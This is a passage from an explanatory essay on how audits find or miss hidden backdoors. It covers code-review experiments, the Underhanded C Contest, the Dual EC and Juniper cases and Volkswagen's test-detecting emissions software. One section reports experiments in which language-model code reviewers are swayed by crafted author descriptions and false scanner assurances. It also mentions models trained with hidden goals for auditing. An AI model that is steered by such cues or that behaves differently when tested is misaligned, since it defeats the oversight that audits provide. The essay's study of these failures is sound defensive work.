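Experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson raise a further doubt about independence, because they found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Two compilers might therefore make the same mistake. Wheeler answers that their result concerned accidental errors across a wide range of inputs, whereas here the compilers process only the source code under test and are very unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. That seems right, but it does not address an attacker who has compromised both compilers.

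Hardware is harder to check. Thompson warned that backdoors become harder to detect at lower levels, and gave the example of microcode, the instructions built into a processor. Wheeler replies that microcode is software, so auditors can apply his method to it. They can also run the check on different kinds of computer, so that an attacker would have to subvert all of them in the same way. But if the user's own processor contains a backdoor, a check on other machines will not reveal it.

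Wheeler argues that auditors could in principle apply diverse double-compiling to chips as well, but they would need a way to tell whether two chips are the same. Real chips have small defects, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. Contracts often prevent even a chip's designers from seeing everything the manufacturer puts on it. On his web page, Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration of a hardware backdoor that may need only one added gate, a basic switching circuit. He also mentions an X-ray technique that could eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its design without damaging it, but he leaves the detection of subverted hardware to future research.

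## Code reviewers who were told, or not told, what to look for

Diverse double-compiling can show that a program matches its source code, but someone still has to read that code and notice any faults. In experiments, reviewers notice far more when they know what kind of fault to look for. This is a problem for auditors because anyone who hides a backdoor will try to choose a kind that nobody is looking for.

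Many developers do not look for security faults unless someone raises the subject. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Only nine mentioned security when asked which issues they focused on during review, but 111 said they always considered it when later asked about security directly.

### An instruction that tripled the detection rate

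In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether an instruction alone would change what reviewers find. They wrote 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service, and planted two flaws in them. The code hashed passwords with MD5, which has well-known weaknesses, and wrote sensitive user data to a log file whenever the database returned an error. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand spotted both flaws.

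The 150 developers did the review online, each randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group received no special instruction. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues, and also gave two of these groups a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had seven, all chosen to fit this code. Both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

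| Group | Found the log-file flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Without the instruction, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one flaw. With it, 84 of 117 (72%) did. A few sentences of instruction thus tripled the probability of detection, which is a very large effect. Braz and colleagues describe the increase in probability as eightfold, but it was the odds that rose about eightfold, from 8:25 to 84:33.

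Afterwards the researchers showed everyone the flaws and asked those who had missed them why. Uninstructed reviewers said they had concentrated on other things, had overlooked the code or did not know enough. One assumed a separate security assessment would take place. Most of the reviewers who had received only the instruction and missed the MD5 flaw blamed a lack of knowledge. That lack may also explain why adding checklists made no significant difference, because a question about weak algorithms does not help someone who believes MD5 is a good one.

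Asking reviewers to think about security in general helped them find the flaws about as much as giving them a checklist that nearly named those flaws. This result does not fit the simplest version of the idea that auditors find what is on their list.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, and those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. They reviewed a short piece of unfamiliar code. Its two flaws were of well-known kinds, and nobody had disguised them. The analysis measured only whether reviewers found these flaws, not how many false alarms they raised, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers flagging more code in general.

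### Whether looking for one fault hides another

A reviewer looking for one kind of fault might overlook others if attention is limited. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers. Each reviewed one of two short Java programs, each with three bugs, two of the same kind and one of another. About half the reviewers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs.

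In the first program, the comment was about a crash that occurs when a caller passes nothing where the program expects a value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the caller has already checked. Thirteen of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment found the other bug of that kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who saw no comment.

The other comparisons fit the idea less well. In the second program, the comment concerned an unusual input that the program's logic handled wrongly, which reviewers normally look for anyway. The matching bug was found by 10 of 22 reviewers with the comment and 8 of 25 without it, which is not a significant difference. Neither comment significantly reduced the share of reviewers who found the other kind of bug. In the first program, 14 of 21 found it with the comment and 14 of 17 without. In the second, 13 of 22 found it with the comment and 16 of 25 without.

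Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, without distracting them. The reminding effect is well supported, but the lack of distraction is less certain because the groups were small. For the bug of a different kind in the first program, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.0, which is compatible with either a severe drop in the odds of finding it or a doubling. The experiment also tested only comments that gave true warnings, whereas a dishonest colleague would be more likely to write that a piece of code is fine.

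These results support the claim that reviewers often miss what they have no reason to look for, but they offer little evidence that a narrow search makes reviewers miss everything else.

Reviewers who are told to look for security flaws can still miss them. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review code with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. In Braz's experiment, 28% of the reviewers with a security instruction found neither flaw. In an earlier experiment, Braz and other colleagues told reviewers who had missed a flaw that it was there. Many then found it, but 60 still could not.

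### Sixty-six lines that fake a warhead inspection

The flaws in those experiments were ordinary mistakes that researchers had inserted. The Underhanded C Contest calls for flaws that are harder to spot. According to Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material*, an entry should pass a code review while secretly doing harm, and the entrant should be able to pass the harmful part off as a bug. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor.

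The 2015 contest dealt with nuclear disarmament. In its scenario, a country presents a warhead, and inspectors measure its radiation to confirm that it contains fissile material such as plutonium. Entrants had to write a function that compares the measurements with a reference pattern. The function returns 1 if they are close enough and 0 if they are not (The Register, 2016). Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson won with a program of 66 lines in three files.

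Åkesson's trick depends on two of the files giving different meanings to `float_t`, the name of a number type. One file includes his own header, which defines `float_t` as a 64-bit number. The other includes only C's standard mathematics header, which defines it as a 32-bit number on an ordinary 64-bit PC. The first file therefore passes a list of 64-bit numbers to the second, which reads each one as two 32-bit numbers.

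The comparison function reads the right number of values, but it reads 32 bits for each instead of 64, so it stops halfway through the measurements. This misreading also shrinks large differences. A 64-bit 1 is read as a zero and about 1.9, and a 64-bit 1,000 as a zero and about 4.5. Very different measurements can then look alike, so a fake warhead can pass.

Each file looks correct on its own. To see the fault, a reviewer has to notice that one file lacks a definition and know that the standard header supplies another with the same name. The compiler accepts the program because C checks each file separately. In the notes that came with the program, Åkesson warns that his documentation "may or may not be misleading". Even a reviewer who found the fault could not prove intent, because a programmer could easily forget to include a header.

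The contest shows what a skilled author can fit into 66 lines, but not how often reviewers would detect it. The judges know that every entry contains a trick, and the organisers choose the entries they admire most. A proper test would mix such programs with ones that contain no trick and give them to reviewers who did not know which were which.

### Hack-a-Vote

A graduate course in computer security at Rice University came closer to such a test in 2003. The instructors had written Hack-a-Vote, a simple electronic voting program of about 2,000 lines of Java. Pairs of students spent two weeks adding malicious changes to it, as if someone had bribed them to rig an election. Each pair then had one week to audit two other pairs' programs. They knew the original program from memory but were not allowed to compare the files directly.

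Several pairs designed their changes to get past testers. One pair's change added votes for a chosen party only on voting terminals numbered above two, because the pair expected testers to set up no more than two. Another pair's change took effect only after voters had cast a certain number of ballots. A third pair changed how the program compared candidates, so that it treated two candidates as the same person if one's name began with the other's full name. One candidate then received both sets of votes, and the other disappeared from the count.

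Two pairs audited each program. At least one pair found every malicious change except an extra start-up option that cut a voting terminal off from the election officials' console. Both pairs found about two in three changes, which implies that a single pair found a given change roughly 80% of the time. Auditors noticed some changes, including the one that merged candidates, without working out what they did. That does not count as detection by Thomas and Francillon's standard.

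That rate is far higher than Braz's uninstructed reviewers achieved, but the students had several advantages. The code was short, tidy and familiar, the rules forbade sweeping changes, and, most importantly, the students knew that someone had tampered with the code. Real auditors usually have to allow for the possibility that there is nothing to find, so they may be tempted to accept an innocent explanation for something odd. However, the students were not professionals and had other courses to attend.

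### The dispute over serious audits

In December 2013, members of a cryptography mailing list argued about whether audits catch backdoors in source code. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, had claimed that audits may miss them. Bill Cox called this nonsense. He reasoned that understanding someone else's code is generally easier than writing it, so an equally capable developer should need far less effort to find a backdoor than its author needed to hide it. Jonathan Thornburg replied that the winners of the Underhanded C Contest suggested otherwise, since they had hidden backdoors in programs of around 100 lines, much shorter than most real cryptographic code.

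In *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, Donald (2013) answered that the example would not have survived his own normal review. In a later message, he wrote that a backdoor was unlikely to survive a serious audit by competent people, but that such audits are expensive. He expected most users of open-source cryptographic code to assume that somebody else would check it, though he thought some people would actually check it themselves.

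An employee of Science Applications International Corporation, which had reviewed the code of a Diebold voting machine, was much more pessimistic. The code had more than 50,000 lines, and the employee thought malicious code would be easy to hide there, with a 99.9% chance of going undetected.

Neither side had measured anything. Donald was judging a program he already knew contained a trick, and the 99.9% figure looks like a guess. Cox overlooks that the author of a backdoor has to hide only one thing, while the reviewer has to understand everything that might hide it. Hack-a-Vote gives Donald some support for small programs whose auditors expect an attack.

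Cost may limit audits more often than reviewers' skill does. The students covered about 4,000 lines in a week of part-time work. At that pace, one pair would need about 12 weeks to review Diebold's 50,000 lines, which an election authority could afford, but nearly five years to review a million. Both estimates are probably too low, because reviewers of larger programs have more connections between parts to follow.

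### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read a million lines of code without tiring, and developers increasingly use them as reviewers. They have found serious faults, including 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered in the Firefox browser, as mentioned in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026). But the paper's own experiments show that a model's verdict can depend on what it has read about the code as well as on the code.

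Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models the same pieces of code with different surrounding text. One version described the code's author as a principal security engineer who had worked in Google's vulnerability research team, and another as a newly hired junior developer. The researchers also varied the task, for example verifying that the code meets security standards or identifying threats, and whether an earlier scan had marked the code as safe or vulnerable.

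All eight models changed some of their verdicts. Between the reassuring and alarming versions, the wording of the task shifted verdicts the most, by 33.2% on average, followed by the earlier result at 23.5% and the author's description at 18.4%. Most models raised fewer alarms after reassuring text, although some raised more when the text concerned authors or earlier results.

Alarming text made the models flag more code as vulnerable, but the increase was nearly the same for safe code as for vulnerable code, so they got no better at telling the two apart. They often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw. Braz's experiment did not rule out the same effect in people. The effect was stronger for flaws that a model can find only by working out what the code does, and a well-made backdoor would usually be such a flaw.

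Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, examined whether models defer to other tools. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Eleven model configurations were given notes from a static analyser and audited functions from these pairs. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing.

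False alarms did little damage. The models tended to look for the check, find it and dispute the note. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, and the models challenged them much less often. True notes added about two points to accuracy, a statistically insignificant gain.

A model's review is less useful to auditors as a second opinion if the model has read a scanner's report first. If the scanner missed a backdoor, its reassuring report makes the model more likely to miss it too. Crafted descriptions can also mislead automated reviewers, although not every experiment has found an effect.

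Both experiments used ordinary vulnerabilities. In the trial by Grabowski and colleagues, which used backdoors planted in compiled programs, the best agent scored 49%, though later models may well do better. That agent mistook a backdoor for normal script handling, much as some of Braz's reviewers assumed that another part of the program took care of a flaw.

### Separate briefs and hidden names

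Giving reviewers better instructions can help more than adding reviewers. In Braz's experiment, a reviewer without a security instruction had a 3% chance of finding the log-file flaw. If reviewers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it would be about 26% for ten reviewers without the instruction and 71% for two reviewers with it.

An audit team could therefore give its members different briefs. One might look for ways around the login, another for data leaving the system, and a third might have to state the purpose of every line, as the evaluators of A1 systems did. The reviewers should also differ in what they know, since an instruction did not help people who had never heard that MD5 was weak. None of these experiments tested dividing the work this way, so it is unknown how much it would help.

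Reviewers who work independently cannot see one another's comments, so they lose the reminders that helped so much in Spadini's first program. They can avoid most of that loss by reviewing the code alone, recording what they find, and then exchanging notes before a second look.

Hiding the author's name and claims would remove some of the cues that swayed the language models. It would also guard against misplaced trust in a colleague, which played a part in the XZ Utils case. But reviewers need to know what a change is for to notice that it does something else. They could read the code first, then read the author's explanation and check each statement in it.

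Liu and Gao tested a version of this with models. Telling a model to be sceptical did not work reliably, and their most promising instruction failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

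### Counting what is left with planted flaws

An audit manager can also measure reviewers by planting flaws without telling them where. Suppose the manager plants 20 flaws and the reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 real flaws that nobody planted. They found 75% of the planted flaws. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the total number of real flaws is

30 ÷ (15/20) = 40

About 10 real flaws would then remain. This estimate is rough because the detection rate, 15 out of 20, comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of real flaws between 33 and 59.

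A larger sample would narrow that range, but the calculation also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. That may be roughly true of accidental flaws if the manager copies typical mistakes, but it is false for a flaw that someone has worked to conceal. Suppose 39 of the 40 real flaws are accidents, which reviewers find 75% of the time, and the last is a backdoor, which they find 5% of the time. They will still find about 30 real flaws and correctly estimate a total of about 40, but the backdoor has a 95% chance of being among the flaws they missed.

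Applying the 75% detection rate for the planted flaws to the backdoor also overstates how much risk a clean audit removes. If 1% of such systems contain a backdoor and reviewers detect 75% of them, an audit that finds no backdoor lowers the probability to about 0.25%, which removes about three quarters of the risk. If reviewers detect only 5%, the probability falls to 0.95%, and the audit has removed about a twentieth of the risk.

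Planting harder flaws would help, and auditors of language models now do something similar by training hidden goals into models for other teams to find. But the manager still has to guess how well the opponent would hide a backdoor. A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. If reviewers miss half of the simple planted flaws, their failure to find a backdoor is very weak evidence that none exists. A perfect score shows only that they can find the kinds of flaws the manager thought to plant.

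## Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard with a possible secret key

Reviewers of Dual_EC_DRBG found where a backdoor could be but could not show that anyone had put one there. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a method of generating random numbers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published as part of a standard in 2006. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that makes its output predictable.

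### How the generator works

Cryptographic software uses some random numbers as secret keys, which nobody else must be able to guess. It sends others openly as nonces, numbers used only once, to distinguish one connection from the next. True randomness is inconvenient to collect in quantity, so programs collect a little and stretch it into a longer sequence with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator stores a secret number called its state. For each block of output, it computes a new state from the old one, then computes the output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output, so the output must not reveal it.

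Dual EC makes these calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s has 256 bits, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on this difficulty.

The standard specifies two points on the curve, P and Q. If x(A) stands for the first coordinate of a point A, and s₁ is the current state, then

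output: r₁ = x(s₁Q), minus its first 16 bits

next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

Someone who sees the output cannot recover s₁, and without s₁ there seems to be no way to reach s₂.

### What the holder of d can do

Every point on this curve is a multiple of Q, so there must be some number d for which P = dQ. An attacker who knows d first restores the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 guesses. The full first coordinate determines the point R = s₁Q, apart from a sign that makes no difference here. Multiplying by d gives

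dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state, from which the attacker can compute what the generator will produce next, including secret keys. Wrong guesses about the missing bits lead to wrong states, which the attacker can eliminate by comparing the output they would produce with the generator's next few bytes. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson tried the attack with their own Q, and 32 bytes of output were enough in every experiment.

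The designer of the generator can obtain d by picking a random number e, publishing Q = eP, and calculating d from e with ordinary arithmetic. A Q made this way looks exactly like one for which nobody knows d, because both are random points. An auditor would have to break elliptic-curve cryptography to find d from P and Q, and even then would not know whether the designer had kept it.

### A backdoor without a trigger

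The holder of d only has to record ordinary traffic and do the calculation on their own computer. The generator therefore behaves identically whether or not anyone holds d, and no number of tests would produce a failure. Reviewers of a product's source code would find that it follows the standard, and a proof of this would succeed, because P and Q are part of the specification.

In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, analysed the output and showed a different fault: it was slightly biased. The bias was a good reason to reject Dual EC, but it exists whether or not anyone knows d. Discarding more of the output would have dealt with both problems. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half of each block instead of 16 bits, which would have left the holder of d with around 2^128 possibilities to try.

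Someone who has d can prove it by publishing the number, but someone who does not have it cannot prove that they lack it. The designers could have removed the doubt only by showing that they had generated Q without learning d. Some neural-network backdoors similarly depend on a secret key.

### What reviewers knew before 2013

In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked his project colleague Don Johnson where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knows that private key can use the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could also have come from a standard procedure, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces this exchange, which became public only in 2014.

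Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005, when the company applied for a patent on ways to use the backdoor and to avoid it. The application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

Ferguson also reported the attack in 2005 to the committee preparing a parallel US standard. By Kelsey's account, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for certification. NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. The standard also required products seeking certification to use the published points. A vendor could therefore avoid the possible backdoor only by giving up certification of its Dual EC generator.

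Shumow and Ferguson explained the attack at a conference in August 2007. They claimed that the generator's security depended on a single problem, and that the designer might already know the answer. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Three months later, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could only be called a backdoor.

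NIST wrote to Schneier that it was keeping the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. This was a poor argument, because the algorithm would have contained no evidence even if someone had kept the numbers.

### The 2013 documents and the withdrawal

Dozens of certified software libraries included Dual EC after 2007, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. Many cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it after that year.

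On 5 September 2013 several newspapers reported on NSA documents from Edward Snowden. *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page on the case, describes the programme in those documents as an effort to make systems exploitable, partly by influencing standards. The *New York Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. It said that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007. The newspaper did not name Dual EC, but its description fits that standard.

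NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. RSA warned its customers by 19 September, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In April 2014 NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and the final revision followed in 2015. Dual EC had therefore stayed in the standard for more than six years after the attack was publicly explained.

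### What is established about intent

The NSA supplied the algorithm. Kelsey (2015) acknowledged this in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* and said that NIST should have rejected or modified the algorithm. Johnson's email is good evidence that the NSA opposed generating Q by a method that would have left nobody knowing d. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

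Nobody has published d, and the claims that the NSA kept it and used it to read anyone's traffic are inferences. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said he had heard only innuendo about the agency weakening algorithms, and no proof. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a blog post about his statement, points out that this is not a denial, since nobody outside the agency can prove anything while how the points were chosen remains classified.

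George also gave an innocent explanation. He said the NSA wanted a slow, ugly generator in the standard for its own use and was happy for everyone else to choose other points. This could explain why the agency resisted replacing a Q that its devices already used. It does not explain why Johnson could not discuss an alternative, and the certification rule prevented others from choosing their own points.

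A March 2007 revision raises further suspicion. The 2006 version let programs mix extra input into the state, which often blocked the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again. The step's stated purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given full protection.

George doubted that the attack was practical and challenged critics to try it with their own points. Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, had already done so. They replaced the points in several widely used libraries and recovered the keys of encrypted web connections. On a small computing cluster, the attack took less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE and about three hours in the slowest case against Microsoft's library.

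A deliberate backdoor seems by far the most likely explanation for all this, but the evidence for it comes from emails, leaked memos and the agency's conduct, not from the algorithm itself.

### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

Someone later exploited the same design against Juniper Networks, which thought it had protected itself. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations use these firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic across the internet. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) reconstructed what had happened by comparing the programs Juniper had released over the years.

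Juniper had introduced Dual EC in October 2008, in version 6.2, with its own Q. In 2012 someone with access to the source code replaced that Q and changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the generator would still pass. Official releases contained the new Q from August 2012 until the announcement more than three years later. Whoever had chosen it could presumably decrypt VPN traffic.

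The intruder had altered Juniper's own source code, so a check that the program matched its source would have found nothing wrong. The new output was indistinguishable from the old. Someone comparing the constant with the one in Juniper's earlier releases could have spotted the change, but apparently nobody did. In October 2013, after the newspaper reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used points the company had generated itself, although by then it was shipping the intruder's.

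The unauthorised code also included a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. This was an ordinary backdoor, and researchers quickly identified it after Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code.

### The error that exposed the output

Juniper had given its customers a second assurance, that Dual EC only supplied starting values for another generator, X9.31. With that arrangement an attacker would never see raw Dual EC output, and knowing d would not have helped. But a programming error cancelled the protection. In outline, the code worked like this:

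```
to produce 32 random bytes:
    index = 0
    reseed()               # fills buffer from Dual EC, sets index to 32
    while index < 32:
        write 8 bytes from X9.31 into buffer
        index = index + 8
    use buffer             # still contains the Dual EC output
```

The reseeding routine and the loop shared the variable `index`. It was already 32 when the program reached the loop, so the loop never ran. In the previous version of ScreenOS, `index` was local to the main routine and the loop worked.

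*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the team's later account, reports that several experienced researchers missed this error even though they knew the routine probably contained one. That hint was much more specific than the one Braz's reviewers had. Willem Pinckaers eventually spotted the error.

Version 6.2 also lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker with only 20 bytes would have had to guess 96 missing bits, which is impractical, but 32 bytes were close to ideal for the attack. To confirm that it worked, the team bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection from recorded traffic.

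As far as outsiders know, Juniper's engineers made the 2008 changes themselves. Each change could have been an honest decision or a mistake, but no one can tell from the released programs. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q and left Dual EC in use, although the company had never shown how it chose that point. It later agreed to remove Dual EC.

### What the certification had examined

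ScreenOS was certified under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), for which accredited laboratories test products against NIST's requirements. The certificate listed X9.31 as the random number generator. Checkoway and colleagues found that Juniper had not sought certification for Dual EC, the generator whose output ScreenOS actually used.

The laboratory failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. Certification includes giving an algorithm fixed inputs and comparing its output with known answers. An algorithm can pass such a test even if the finished product never calls it. To find the fault, the laboratory would have had to trace the random bytes back from where the product used them to their source.

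Testing the product's output could have exposed one fault, a separate bug that kept the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce from ever being zero. With correct random numbers, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing no zero in either position across 500 nonces. A tester who noticed the missing zeros would have found a formatting error and perhaps looked further, but the bug would have been there with either Q.

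Certification also missed a much more obvious failure. A certified version of the open-source library OpenSSL included Dual EC, but selecting that generator always made the self-test fail, so probably nobody had ever used it in that version.

### Constants that anyone can check

Dual EC's designers could have avoided the suspicion by generating Q from a published seed. They could have put the seed through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, and used the result as the first coordinate of Q. Anyone could then repeat the calculation, and the designers would not know d unless they could break elliptic-curve cryptography. P would also have to be generated this way or already be a standard point. Otherwise, the designers could generate Q from the seed, choose d and publish P = dQ.

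This remedy is less reliable when the secret is a rare weakness instead of a number like d. Suppose only the designer knows of a weakness that affects one elliptic curve in a million. The designer can try seeds until the hash produces a weak curve, then publish that seed. Anyone can check that the seed produces the curve, but they can't tell that the designer rejected other seeds first.

Designers therefore often start from familiar numbers such as π or the square root of 2, which are supposed to leave no room for choice. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), a paper written as mock advice to a saboteur, shows that the designer can still choose which familiar number to use, how to write it as bits, which hash function to use and what to do when the first result is unsuitable. Even with only 17 familiar numbers and their reciprocals, plausible variations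 on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a published standard, produced millions of candidate curves.

If a weakness affects one curve in a million, the chance that at least one of a million candidates is weak is about 63%. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much freedom a designer has by searching for curves with harmless but equally rare properties. They did not find a weakness that affects one curve in a million.

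The same freedom would hardly have helped someone trying to obtain d for Dual EC. Even if they had stored 2^80 points with known values of d and could try a million versions of Q, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 2^156. A checkable Q would therefore have prevented the backdoor that Shumow and Ferguson described. For a curve or any other constant that might have an undiscovered weakness, auditors also need to know who chose the procedure and whether they chose it before seeing its output.

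## Volkswagen's emissions software, which recognised the test

Emissions regulators in the United States tested the software that ran Volkswagen's diesel cars, whereas the laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls tested a random number generator that the product never used. The regulators' measurements were accurate. But the software fully controlled pollution only while the driving looked like a laboratory test, so the regulators learned almost nothing about the same cars' emissions on the road.

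Before a car goes on sale, a laboratory runs it on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile called a test cycle. The main US cycle, FTP-75, takes 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Regulators publish the cycles so that any independent laboratory can repeat a test. Manufacturers therefore know the exact conditions in advance. With a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage, US law prohibits defeat devices, which make emission controls less effective in normal driving.

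### How the software recognised a test

In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, described the device in detail. It was part of the program in the engine control unit, a computer made by Bosch that decides how much fuel to inject and how to treat the exhaust. In outline, the version they reconstructed worked like this:

```
at engine start:
    test_mode = true, if temperatures and air pressure are in range
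while driving:
    for each stored test profile:
        if distance covered is outside the profile's limits for this time:
            rule out that profile until the next start
    if every profile is ruled out:
        test_mode = false
```

A car covers roughly 6 km in the first ten minutes of the FTP-75 test. On a motorway at 120 km/h it covers 20 km in the same time, so the software can rule out that test. The starting conditions excluded very little, since they allowed engine temperatures from −50 to 140 °C.

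The software ran the car in test mode until the driving no longer matched a test. Staying in test mode on the road only kept emissions low for longer than necessary, whereas leaving it during a test could have exposed the device. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine switched to a more polluting fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on.

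In test mode, Volkswagen's software could change the fuel injection and send more exhaust gas back through the engine. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000.

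The trap door that Anderson put into Linux stayed off until someone sent a rare packet. Volkswagen's device was active during nearly all driving and turned off when it recognised the regulators' test. Anyone who measured a car's exhaust on an ordinary road could therefore detect the device's effects.

### Three cars on Californian roads

Engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California. The report identified the cars only by letter. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirmed that two were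 Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. The third was a BMW X5.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | Laboratory result on FTP-75 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

High emissions on the road would not have been enough to suggest cheating, because hills make an engine work harder and even the BMW exceeded the limit on them. The contrast with the laboratory results was more suspicious, particularly because the engines were already warm for the road tests. Diesel cars normally emit the most nitrogen oxides just after a cold start, which the FTP-75 laboratory test includes.

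Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They did not claim to have found a defeat device and limited their conclusions to these three cars. Their measurements showed that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road, but not whether the cause was a defect, a permitted engine setting or deliberate deception.

### How regulators obtained the admission

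In May 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) confronted Volkswagen with the findings. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. DieselNet's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to US criminal charges, agrees to pay $4.3 billion* (2017) reproduces the US Justice Department's account of what the update did. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that test mode was damaging exhaust hardware, so they changed the software to start in road mode and switch only when it recognised a test. They also activated a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. Employees told regulators that the update would improve emissions and durability.

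Contag and colleagues found code for such a steering check in Passat software from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. In their reconstruction, if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled out certain tests. Its profiles for these tests had loose limits on time and distance, and one matched ten known test cycles, so the steering check helped distinguish the tests from ordinary driving.

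The recall did little to reduce emissions. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the EPA and CARB refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It made the admission on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015). Fifteen days later, the two agencies formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, roughly half a million of them in the United States.

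The regulators knew about the anomaly for more than a year without knowing its cause. Volkswagen probably stopped concealing the cause because the regulators refused to approve its new models. Few auditors have comparable power over the organisation they audit.

### Reading the engine software without its source code

Contag and colleagues worked without Bosch's source code. They analysed firmware images, which are copies of the compiled program in the engine control unit, and got some of them from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also used technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online, and checked that the key parts of these documents matched the code.

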